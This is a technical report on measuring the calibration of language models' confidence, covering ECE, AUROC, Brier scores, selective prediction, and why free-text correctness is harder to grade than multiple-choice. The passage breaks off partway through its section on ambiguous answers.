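# Measuring uncertainty in long-form and multiple-choice answers from language models: why free-text correctness is harder to score

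## Confidence, correctness and calibration

A large language model's wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that tries to estimate the probability that each answer is right. With reliable estimates, a hospital or a software company could send the doubtful answers to a person and use the rest without review.

Testing whether a model's confidence can be trusted requires three things: a confidence score for each answer, a correctness label that marks the same answer "right" or "wrong", and a metric that compares scores with labels over many answers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division and calls whatever produces the label a "correctness function". This report calls it a grader, which can be a person or a program.

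### Where confidence scores come from

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it actually wrote gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(t_i \mid \text{question}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens. Since the factors are nearly always below 1, long answers score low whatever their content. At 0.95 per token, a five-token answer gets 0.77 and a twenty-token answer 0.36. The usual remedy is the geometric mean, the $L$-th root of the product, which gives 0.95 in both cases. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) adopts it. But Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that using it assumes uncertainty is independent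 of length. That is sometimes roughly true, but it may well be false when a question calls for a two-word answer and the model writes a paragraph.

A second approach is to ask the model for an answer and a percentage, and use the percentage as the confidence score. This needs no access to token probabilities, which many commercial models do not expose. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried many versions of the prompt: answer and percentage together, the percentage in a later turn, several guesses with a percentage each, and phrases such as "likely" that they converted to numbers with a survey of 123 people. Calibration varied a lot between versions. On science exam questions, the calibration error of gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, fell from 0.234 when the prompt asked for one guess to 0.065 when it asked for four. However, a stated percentage is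 itself generated text, and Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that models tend to reuse a handful of values.

P(True) sits between these two. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had the model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer with two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". The score is the probability the model gives to the first option. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, divide this by the total probability of both options to exclude irrelevant tokens. If the probabilities are hidden, a tester can ask repeatedly and count how often the model answers "True", a variant that *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) includes.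 In the 2022 experiments, P(True) was poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no solved examples, with typical scores close to 50%. Adding examples helped. For short answers, it also helped to show the model several of its own samples before asking about one of them.

The last family samples the same question many times and measures agreement. If seven of ten sampled answers coincide, the confidence in that answer is 0.7. Someone has to decide which answers coincide, and for sentences that is a question of meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar put two answers in one cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question, with a smaller language model checking the implications. They then add up the probabilities within each cluster $c$ and compute the semantic entropy:

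$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treated as three different answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33, which better reflects how unsure the model is. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, add a version that only counts the answers in each cluster and needs no token probabilities. They also note that the method misses common misconceptions absorbed in training, because the model will repeat them in every sample and its answers will agree perfectly.

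Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) state in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* that any real-valued score can rank answers, but calibration requires a score between 0 and 1 that can be read as a probability. An entropy of 0.33 is not a 33% probability. A formula can convert entropy to that range, for example by assigning confidence 1 to zero entropy and lower confidence as entropy rises, but this conversion alone does not make the score calibrated.

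### Calibration

Scores are calibrated if they match frequencies: of a hundred answers with confidence 0.8, about eighty should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

No finite test can check every value of $p$, so testers sort the answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which Guo and colleagues credit to Naeini and colleagues (2015):

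$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

The total number of answers is $n$. Bin $m$ holds $|B_m|$ of them, with accuracy $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ and mean confidence $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$. Zero is perfect.

Take ten answers. Five have confidence 0.9, and four of those are right. The other five have confidence 0.6, and three are right. The upper group has accuracy 0.8, a gap of 0.1. The lower group has accuracy 0.6 and no gap. Each group is half of the total, so

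$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.05$$

On average the scores are five percentage points off, all of it overconfidence in the upper group.

Published ECE figures are not always directly comparable, because papers calculate ECE differently. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equally many predictions in each. Matta and colleagues take the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, and Tian and colleagues describe theirs as an average of the squared gaps. The same ten answers score 0.07 under Matta and colleagues' formula and 0.005 under the one Tian and colleagues describe. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that the choice of bins alone can change which uncertainty method ranks best.

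### Ranking, and having one without the other

Often the user cares less about the exact percentage than about whether right answers score higher than wrong ones. AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with half credit for a tie:

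$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Seven of the ten answers are right and three are wrong, which makes 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 8 pairs, the right answer scores 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6. In 3 pairs, the scores are reversed. The remaining 10 pairs are ties, which count as half each and add 5. The total is 13 out of 21, or about 0.62.

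The half credit for ties matters when models state their confidence as percentages, because ties are then common. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020), a theoretical paper that includes the half credit in its definition of AUROC, notes that many people leave it out because ties are rare. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) prints a formula that counts only strict wins. On the ten answers, that formula would give 8/21, or 0.38, which is worse than chance even though the scores carry some information.

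A confidence score can be calibrated without ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. If all ten answers get a confidence of 0.7, their overall accuracy, ECE falls to zero, but AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie. Lin and colleagues and Matta and colleagues both use this constant score to show that calibration alone proves little. The constant score is also calibrated only on average. If the first five questions were history and the last five chemistry, 0.7 would be too low for one subject and too high for the other.

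Scores can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If 70% of a model's answers are right, and every right answer scores 0.98 and every wrong answer 0.92, AUROC is 1. But a user who reads 0.92 as the probability that an answer is right will be misled, because every answer with that score is wrong. With ten equal-width bins, all the answers fall into the top bin and ECE is 0.26. With twenty, the right and wrong answers fall into different bins, and ECE is 0.29 for the same scores.

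Models do give nearly constant scores in practice. Müller and colleagues describe polarization, in which confidence is close to the same extreme value whether an answer is right or wrong. A model that assigns 0.99 to every answer and is right 95% of the time has an ECE of only 0.04, but its scores are useless for finding the errors. Müller and colleagues therefore plot the distribution of scores next to the ECE.

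### The Brier score

Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. It responds to calibration and to the separation of right from wrong answers, and it needs no bins. With $c_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting an honest probability. The ten answers score 0.205. This is a penalty for miscalibration (0.005), minus a reward for separating easier from harder questions (0.010), plus by far the largest term, which depends only on overall accuracy (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.210).

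| Confidence given to the same ten answers | ECE (ten bins) | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five, 0.6 for five | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.205 |
| 0.7 for all | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| 0.98 if right, 0.92 if wrong | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.254 |

The accuracy term makes it risky to read a Brier score as a measure of calibration. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for percentages on 200 four-option questions. Their baseline is a guesser who picks at random and always states 25%, which gives an expected score of 0.1875. Five models did worse, and the paper takes that as a sign of poor calibration. But the guesser scores well largely because it is so predictably wrong. The ten answers above also score worse than the guesser, at 0.205, although their ECE is only 0.05. The score of the worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, does indicate poor calibration,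 because it was 0.367 and stating 50% every time would score 0.25 regardless of accuracy.

The accuracy term also hides differences in confidence estimates among the best scorers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most accurate model, scored 0.103 with 82.7% of its answers right, while a human volunteer scored 0.105 with 70.5% right. Assigning every answer a confidence equal to overall accuracy would have given the model about 0.143 and the volunteer about 0.208, so the volunteer's confidence estimates improved the score far more. This was one person with internet access and a minute per question, so the comparison shows little beyond how to read the metric.

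### Answering only when confident

The most direct use of a confidence score is to withhold the answers that fall below a threshold. This is selective prediction, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe it with two quantities. For a threshold $\theta$,

$$\mathrm{coverage}(\theta) = \frac{\text{answers with } c \ge \theta}{\text{all answers}}, \qquad \mathrm{risk}(\theta) = \frac{\text{wrong answers with } c \ge \theta}{\text{answers with } c \ge \theta}$$

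Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the scores are informative, also lowers risk. The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage. In the ten-answer example, a threshold of 0.6 keeps all ten answers, with a risk of 0.3, and a threshold of 0.9 keeps five, with a risk of 0.2.

Only the order of the scores matters here, as Geifman and El-Yaniv say explicitly. They did not treat their image classifier's scores as true probabilities, yet they could hold the error to 2% while still answering for almost 60% of the images, counting a prediction as right if the true label was among the classifier's top five. However, they needed labelled examples to find the threshold. Someone without labelled examples who sets the threshold at 0.9 and expects at most one error in ten is relying on calibration.

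Ties also make some levels of coverage unreachable. Suppose a user of the ten answers wants to cover 80% of the questions. A threshold can admit only half the answers or all of them, and admitting all gives an accuracy of 0.70. A program that breaks ties at random will admit three of the five answers at 0.6 and report an expected accuracy of 0.725, which no threshold can achieve. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) traces this practice to existing software, including the benchmarking toolkit LM-Polygraph, and finds that it inflates the results for stated percentages in particular.

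### Who supplies the label

Every figure so far depends on knowing that seven answers were right and three were wrong. On a multiple-choice test, we can check this against the answer key. Tian and colleagues asked for free-text answers and found correctness hard to establish, especially when the data set gave only one reference answer and none of its paraphrases. They used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 to make the comparison. Labels produced this way are estimates, as Santilli and colleagues stress, and their errors carry over into every metric computed from them. This leaves open who or what should judge free-text answers, and how far the measured calibration can be trusted when some of those judgments are wrong.

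## What multiple-choice questions make easy, and what they change

Each multiple-choice question comes with a right answer marked by a letter, so a one-line program can check the model's reply against it. Müller and colleagues built their benchmark on multiple-choice and numerical questions for this reason. A human or model judge would have made grading errors, and the researchers could not have told those apart from bad confidence scores.

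Options also simplify the confidence score. The number of possible free-text answers grows exponentially with length, as Testoni and Calixto (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap*, a study of clinical questions, so nobody can list them all with their probabilities. Many also mean the same thing. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability of one answer between them, and Kadavath and colleagues would not expect calibrated probabilities from a model that has not seen the options. If the prompt lists the options and the model replies with a letter, both wordings become "B". The uncertainty then applies to one discrete choice instead of a whole sequence, as *I-CALM* (2026) puts it. Semantic entropy is also easier to compute. Testoni and Calixto group ten sampled answers by the option each one selects, so they don't need a second model to compare meanings.

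A model can still start its reply with something other than a letter. Suppose the next-token probabilities are 0.30 for B, 0.06 for A, 0.03 for C and 0.01 for D, and the remaining 0.60 goes to words such as "The" or "Let's". The usual remedy is to divide each letter's probability by the total for all the letters:

$$c_k = \frac{p(\text{letter}_k)}{\sum_j p(\text{letter}_j)}$$

The total is 0.40, so dividing B's 0.30 by it gives B a confidence of 0.75, and the four confidences sum to one. He, Cui and colleagues (2023) explain in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* that this division removes the probability that the model replies with a letter at all. Here that probability is 0.40, and the raw 0.30 is 0.40 multiplied by 0.75, the probability of B if the model replies with a letter, which is the only factor that concerns the answer.

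The second factor can vary widely. With the prompt that Müller and colleagues chose, base models, which have only learned to continue text, put an average of 24% of their probability on the four letters. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, put 99% there. Without the division, a base model's confidence in its answers would look much lower than it is.

### Good calibration, and what post-training did to it

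In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues used lettered answer options to test models of up to 52 billion parameters on exam questions, logic problems and questions that invite popular misconceptions. The largest models were well calibrated, even on logic problems they often got wrong. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt contained solved examples.

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed calibration plots for two versions of GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The pre-trained model was highly calibrated, but calibration was clearly worse after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) still reports a large improvement over GPT-3.5 on practice material for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of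 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability.

The GPT-4 plots include the probability of every option, chosen or not, and this makes a difference to ECE. Take a model that always gives its chosen option a probability of 1 and is right 80% of the time. Counting only the chosen options, its ECE is 0.20. Counting all four options per question, a quarter of the points have confidence 1 and a gap of 0.20. The other three quarters have confidence 0, and 6.7% of those options are right after all. ECE is now

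$$0.25 \times 0.20 + 0.75 \times 0.067 = 0.10$$

for exactly the same behaviour. He and colleagues count only the chosen option.

He and colleagues compared Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their assistant versions on seven tasks. The assistant versions had higher ECE at every size, and solved examples in the prompt hardly helped. They also followed Mistral 7B through the two stages of training that produced the assistant Zephyr. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses, left its confidence unchanged. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, raised it sharply. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), which measured confidence over the meanings of answers, also found the DPO version of Zephyr badly calibrated and the earlier stages better. But both results come from the same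 model family, and in a Llama model that He and colleagues followed, confidence was already rising during supervised fine-tuning.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) adds a newer model, Qwen3-4B. Supervised fine-tuning cut its calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO made its confidence less reliable. The paper attributes the difference to what each method optimizes, and a simple case shows the idea. Suppose that, for some kind of question with two options, B is right 70% of the time, and the model chooses B with probability $p$. Supervised training minimizes the expected log loss, which is lowest when the model is honest:

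$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p) \quad\text{is lowest at } p = 0.7$$

Reinforcement learning that pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one maximizes the expected reward:

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) \quad\text{is highest at } p = 1$$

Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, so the probability need not go all the way to 1.

Kadavath and colleagues largely undid the damage in their own assistant models by increasing the temperature to $T = 2.5$, which means raising each option's probability to the power $1/T$ and renormalizing. An option at 0.99, with the other three sharing the rest equally, drops to 0.76. The same temperature worked on three evaluations, although they warned that more intensive training might cause damage that this adjustment could not repair.

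### When confidence collapses

In 2026, Müller and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 comparison on about twenty open-weight models from six developers, including base models, instruction-tuned models and reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The questions came from MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science), a multiple-choice version of GSM8K (arithmetic) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Each prompt contained three solved examples and asked for a single letter. The software blocked every token except the answer letters at that position, and the normalized probability of the chosen letter was the confidence score. For reasoning models, the researchers measured this probability after the chain of thought.

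Many instruction-tuned models were polarized, putting almost all of the probability on one letter in question after question. Instruction-tuned Mistral models were the exception. Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning and also put almost all of the probability on one letter. The reasoning of Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models covered several options before reaching an answer. Their probabilities stayed spread out, and they were about as well calibrated as the base models, or better.

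Müller and colleagues suspect that training methods explain the pattern, but say they cannot show this without access to the training details. The evidence for a difference between developers is also thin, because it comes from only six reasoning models. The comparison includes no OpenAI base model, so it cannot show how training changed gpt-oss. Magistral almost never finished its reasoning, so the researchers cut it off after 4,096 tokens and added an instruction to respond with a letter. Its probabilities therefore come from interrupted reasoning.

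High letter probabilities after a chain of thought are not surprising in any case. Once the text has concluded that the answer is B, there is little doubt about the next letter. The doubt lies in which chain of thought $r$ the model happened to write:

$$p(\text{B} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_r p(r \mid \text{question})\; p(\text{B} \mid \text{question}, r)$$

If six of ten runs end in B and four in C, and each run gives its own letter a probability of 0.99, the overall probability of B is about 0.6. A single run can't show this, so Müller and colleagues compare the final answers of repeated runs in their second experiment.

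Collapsed scores also make ECE hard to interpret. The model in the earlier example, which gives every answer 0.99, has an ECE of only 0.04 when 95% of its answers are right. On a harder test where it gets 50% right, its ECE would be 0.49, with no change in its scores. Müller and colleagues found much higher ECE on GSM8K and GPQA than on MMLU, and infer that letter probabilities become unreliable when a question takes several steps of reasoning. But for a collapsed model, lower accuracy alone would produce the same increase.

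Müller and colleagues distinguish polarization from ordinary overconfidence. With ordinary overconfidence, answers scored at 0.9 might be right 70% of the time and answers scored at 0.7 right 50% of the time, so subtracting 0.2 fixes the scores. They argue that no such correction can help a collapsed model, because the remaining differences between its scores are mostly noise. A temperature of 2.5 would do little, since an option at 0.999999 would still be at 0.99. But they did not try other temperatures, and a high enough one will spread out any set of scores. The spread is useful only if right answers still score slightly higher than wrong ones. AUROC would measure this, but they include it only for completeness.

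### What the options give away

A language model can pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do this. They used each dataset's training set where there was one and half of the test set otherwise, and measured accuracy on questions left out of training.

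| Test | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone | Share beyond guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |

The last column assumes that the classifier either identifies the right option or picks one at random, with equal probability for each. If it identifies the right option for a share $s$ of questions with $m$ options each, its accuracy is $s + (1-s)/m$, and solving for $s$ gives the figures shown.

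TruthfulQA v2 has only one wrong option per question. This was meant to fix a flaw in the original, where picking the odd one out scored well. MMLU-Pro has ten options instead of MMLU's four, which should make guessing harder. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that wrong options written by language models are easier to tell from the right answer.

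This doesn't prove that models use these cues when they can read the question. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. But the possibility that models use them limits what we can conclude from good calibration on such a test. A model that relies on cues in the options can be perfectly calibrated, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 0.8 confidence are right. Without the options, it loses those cues, and its answers at 0.8 confidence may no longer be right 80% of the time.

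### Guessing and option order

On a four-option question, random guessing is right 25% of the time on average, and a model's confidence, the highest of four probabilities that sum to one, cannot be below 0.25. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) varied the number of options for the same factual questions, drawing the options from a pool of 60. Accuracy and confidence both fell as the number of options grew. In generative models with fewer than a billion parameters, confidence fell faster, and calibration error shrank. In the larger Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy fell faster at first, and calibration error grew, then levelled off at 15 to 20 options. A calibration figure from a four-option test therefore may not hold for a ten-option test of the same knowledge.

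The order of the options also matters, because models favour some letters or positions. Suppose a model has no preference between two answers, but a bias doubles the odds of whichever comes first. It gives the first answer a probability of 0.67. When the order is swapped, the same answer gets 0.33, and averaging over both orders gives the correct 0.5. A study that uses a single order counts part of this bias as confidence in the answer. Testoni and Calixto shuffle the options four times per question, and again for every sampled answer.

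### An offered answer and a written one

Even without cues or habits, choosing an option and writing an answer are different tasks with different probabilities. Suppose a model faces an obscure question. Left to itself, it would write the right answer 6% of the time, one of three particular wrong answers 2% of the time, and something else the other 92%. Now a test offers the right answer and those three wrong ones. If the model keeps the same proportions, its confidence in the right option is

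$$\frac{0.06}{0.06 + 0.02} = 0.75$$

Both numbers can be calibrated, because over many such questions the model would pick the right option 75% of the time and write the right answer 6% of the time. Real models may not follow this rule exactly, but Chandak and colleagues show the effect in an MMLU-Pro question where DeepSeek v3 picked the right option but wrote a wrong answer when it saw the question without the options. They also find that multiple-choice scores agree poorly with careful grading of models' written answers.

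Kadavath and colleagues also distinguished between weighing options against each other, which is all an ordinary test requires, and judging each one on its own. To test whether a model could do the second, they replaced the last option with "none of the above", so that the model could no longer assume that one of the concrete answers was right. Accuracy on MMLU dropped sharply and calibration got much worse. The 52-billion-parameter model was biased against choosing "none of the above", even when given twenty solved examples. It did better when it judged one proposed answer at a time as true or false. In that format it was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident.

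Stated confidence has similar problems when a model is given an answer to rate. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave five open models answers without saying who had written them. On average, the models gave the reference answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model, and in 22% of the pairs they gave it less. Wording made a bigger difference. Where a dataset listed several correct forms of an answer, confidence was 0.114 higher for the main form than for the first alternative. When a model had answered a question wrongly, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer. Confidence also depends on who the answer is attributed to. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that chat models are more confident in an answer they have given themselves than in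 the same answer from a user.

### The same questions with and without options

To isolate the effect of the format, a study has to ask the same questions both ways. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) does this with the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA. Models answer each question in free text and also choose from four options, the right answer and three wrong ones that GPT-4o mini wrote. The paper then compares the expected calibration error (ECE) of the two versions.

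Guessing alone can make a model look much better calibrated on multiple-choice questions than on free-text ones. Suppose a model can answer 20% of the questions, guesses evenly on the rest when it has options, and always states 80% confidence. In free text, its accuracy is 0.20 and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.60. With four options, its accuracy rises to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40 and its ECE falls by a third, to 0.40, even though its stated confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Grading also changes, because free-text answers need a judge. *Mind the Confidence Gap* found that smaller language models often misclassified answers when used as judges.

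Kim and Kang also asked questions in both formats, using MMLU and SciQ, a set of school science questions. They compared a model's stated confidence with the probability of its answer tokens to see which works better, and tested how much the result depends on whether they read the token probability after the bare question or after the full prompt that had produced the answer. In free text, where they included two more datasets, switching between these contexts changed the ECE difference between the two scores by 0.287 on average, about as much as the difference itself, and the AUROC difference by 0.189. In the multiple-choice format, the ECE difference changed by at most 0.057 for four of the five models, but by 0.148 and 0.343 for Qwen3.5-9B. The AUROC difference changed by 0.043 on average.

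Multiple choice looks much more stable here, but some of this stability comes from the instructions. The bare multiple-choice prompt included an instruction to reply with only a letter, while the bare free-text prompt didn't specify the form of the answer. When Kim and Kang used a free-text prompt that asked for just a short guess, the movement fell to 0.113 in ECE and 0.050 in AUROC. The AUROC movement was then almost the same as for multiple choice.

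Free-text answers can also be graded more or less strictly. Kim and Kang normally accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. Requiring an exact match lowered accuracy by 0.106 on average. Token probabilities from the bare question were mostly below accuracy, while stated confidence was above it, so lower accuracy was closer to the token probabilities and further from stated confidence. This shifted the difference between their ECEs by 0.181. With token probabilities from the full prompt, both scores were above accuracy, and the difference shifted by only 0.005.

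Studies disagree on which score is better in free text. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) removed the options from a sample of GlobalMMLU Lite, a multilingual exam set, and tested five models. Stated confidence was better calibrated than the average token probability. The paper explains that a letter's probability directly reflects the choice of answer, while average token probabilities in free text also reflect fluency, length and common filler words. Kim and Kang found the opposite on average, with an ECE of 0.433 for stated confidence and about 0.31 for token probabilities under the full prompt. Their prompt asked only for a guess and a probability, and replies could be at most 32 tokens long. This left little room for filler, which may explain the disagreement.

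A multiple-choice test cannot show either result. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tests models' checks of their own answers using only multiple-choice questions, and it warns against assuming that its findings hold for open-ended generation.

### Turning free text into options

Some researchers have tried to get the benefits of multiple-choice options for free-text questions. In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (2023), Ren, Zhao and colleagues sampled four answers to each question from Google's PaLM 2, removed duplicates and labelled the rest with letters. They then asked the model which answer was correct and used the letter's probability as the confidence score. They shuffled the options and averaged the results to cancel the effect of order.

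On the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, the new score picked better answers than the probability of the full text did. It was also better at separating right answers from wrong ones across questions, but its AUROC of 0.53 was still barely above chance. (Ren and colleagues call their measure "calibration-AUC", but it is AUROC and says nothing about calibration.)

| Confidence score (PaLM 2) | Accuracy of selected answers | AUROC |
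|---|---|---|
| Probability of the full text | 48% | 0.40 |
| The same, corrected for length | 53% | 0.50 |
| Probability of the letter | 58% | 0.53 |
| Probability of "none of the above", reversed | 58% | 0.73 |
| True/false question about one answer | 59% | 0.74 |
| Letter to select, true/false and "none of the above" to score | 58% | 0.75 |

The writer of a multiple-choice question makes sure that exactly one option is right. When answers are sampled from a model instead, several different answers may be right, and they share the probability. If two right answers have a probability of 0.45 each, the model's top confidence is 0.45, even though it puts 0.90 on being right. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* found that as the number of correct answers to a question rose, models were right more often but their confidence fell. The paper's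 remedy is to add up the probabilities of several high-confidence answers.

If no sampled answer is right, the error is in the opposite direction. Normalized probabilities must sum to one, so the best of four wrong answers gets at least 0.25, and it can get 0.9 just by being more plausible than the other three. Ren and colleagues added "none of the above" and treated a high probability for it as a sign that the selected answer was wrong. This raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.73. It could not raise accuracy, because a right answer that the model never sampled is not on the list, and the system can then only decline to answer.

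The improvement is consistent with the trouble that Kadavath and colleagues had with "none of the above", because they measured how often the model used the option and how well calibrated it was, while Ren and colleagues measured ranking. A model can give the option far too little probability on every question and still give it more on questions where all the sampled answers are wrong. Ren and colleagues did not compute ECE, because their scores are not necessarily probabilities.

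Without listing any options, the true/false question, a version of P(True), did as well as "none of the above". The large gains also come from one model. On GPT-3, every score had an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.52, and "none of the above" could not be tested because the API did not expose the probabilities it needs.

The later *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) has the model write plausible alternative answers and uses them to calibrate its stated confidence. The paper argues that writing these alternatives takes much less knowledge than answering the question. Anyone who understands an obscure question but doesn't know the answer can still invent wrong answers that would fool someone else who doesn't know it.

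None of these conversions makes the answers easier to grade, because they give the sampled answers letters but no answer key. Ren and colleagues took their correctness labels from GPT-judge, a version of GPT-3 trained on human ratings, which predicts human judgments of truthfulness with 90–95% accuracy.

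## What it means for a free-text answer to be correct

Every question $Q$ has a set of acceptable answers, $\mathcal{A}_Q$. Chandak and colleagues define correctness as membership in that set, so the correctness label of a response $R$ is

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R \in \mathcal{A}_Q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A multiple-choice test reduces the set of correct answers to one listed option. In free text, the set is usually large, and nobody has listed it. There are infinitely many ways to write the number 0.5, but a program can check whether two expressions are equal, which it can't do for ordinary sentences. Testers usually have a single reference answer, so someone must decide whether a different response is also correct.

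The definition also assumes that it is clear which answers belong to the set. Chandak and colleagues ensured this by keeping only questions that were specific enough to answer without options and had only one correct answer, not counting paraphrases. This removed more than half of their original multiple-choice questions, and the remaining ones skewed towards science and engineering.

### Answers that are hard to label

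When it is unclear whether an answer should be labeled correct, the cause can be the question, the answer, or the standard (the reference answer and the rules for applying it). Some of the evidence comes from *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026), which turned multiple-choice questions into free-text ones. A physician reviewed 71 answers on which a medical expert had contradicted the unanimous verdict of seven model graders. Because these answers were selected for disagreement, the counts show what people and models disagree about, but not how often experts accept such answers in general.

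Suppose the question is "When did people first land on the Moon?" and the reference answer is "July 1969". The response "in the seventh month of 1969" is correct because it paraphrases the reference answer. If a string-matching rule rejects it, the fault is in the rule, which treats one wording as the only correct answer.

The response "1969" is harder to label, because the question doesn't say how precise the date must be. Asking "In which month and year?" would make that clear. Lasik and colleagues found twelve answers that were less specific than the official one, all to questions that left the level of detail open. The experts accepted eight and rejected four. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) describes the same problem with legal answers. A model grader rejected some answers that were consistent with the facts but underspecified, while people accepted them.

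A question can also have two meanings. The answer to "On what date did Neil Armstrong step onto the Moon?" is 20 July 1969 in Houston but 21 July in Greenwich, and the question doesn't name a time zone. Removing the options from a multiple-choice question often creates this kind of ambiguity. Lasik and colleagues found 20 answers that fitted a valid reading of the question but not the reading the answer key was based on. In three cases, the original question asked which of the listed statements was false, and without the list the models wrote their own false statements. The experts accepted 19 of the 20 answers, although 13 came from one annotator whose grading the researchers considered unreliable.

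The prompt "Name someone who has walked on the Moon" is clear but has twelve right answers. A grader that accepts only the reference answer, "Buzz Aldrin", would wrongly reject "Alan Bean". Annotators for *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) looked up sources for 400 answers from EVOUNA, a dataset of open-ended answers with correctness labels. They estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect are factually correct, and about 4% of those marked correct are factually wrong. A model whose confidence matched its true accuracy would look overconfident when scored against such labels.

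A model asked whether 91 is prime might reply, "No, because it is divisible by 3." The conclusion is right, but the reason is wrong, since 91 is 7 × 13. Whether the answer counts as correct depends on whether the grading standard covers reasoning. The grading rules of the Thai bar exam do cover it, as Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*. Under those rules, a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning earns at most 1 point out of 10, while a wrong conclusion with good reasoning earns 2 to 4.

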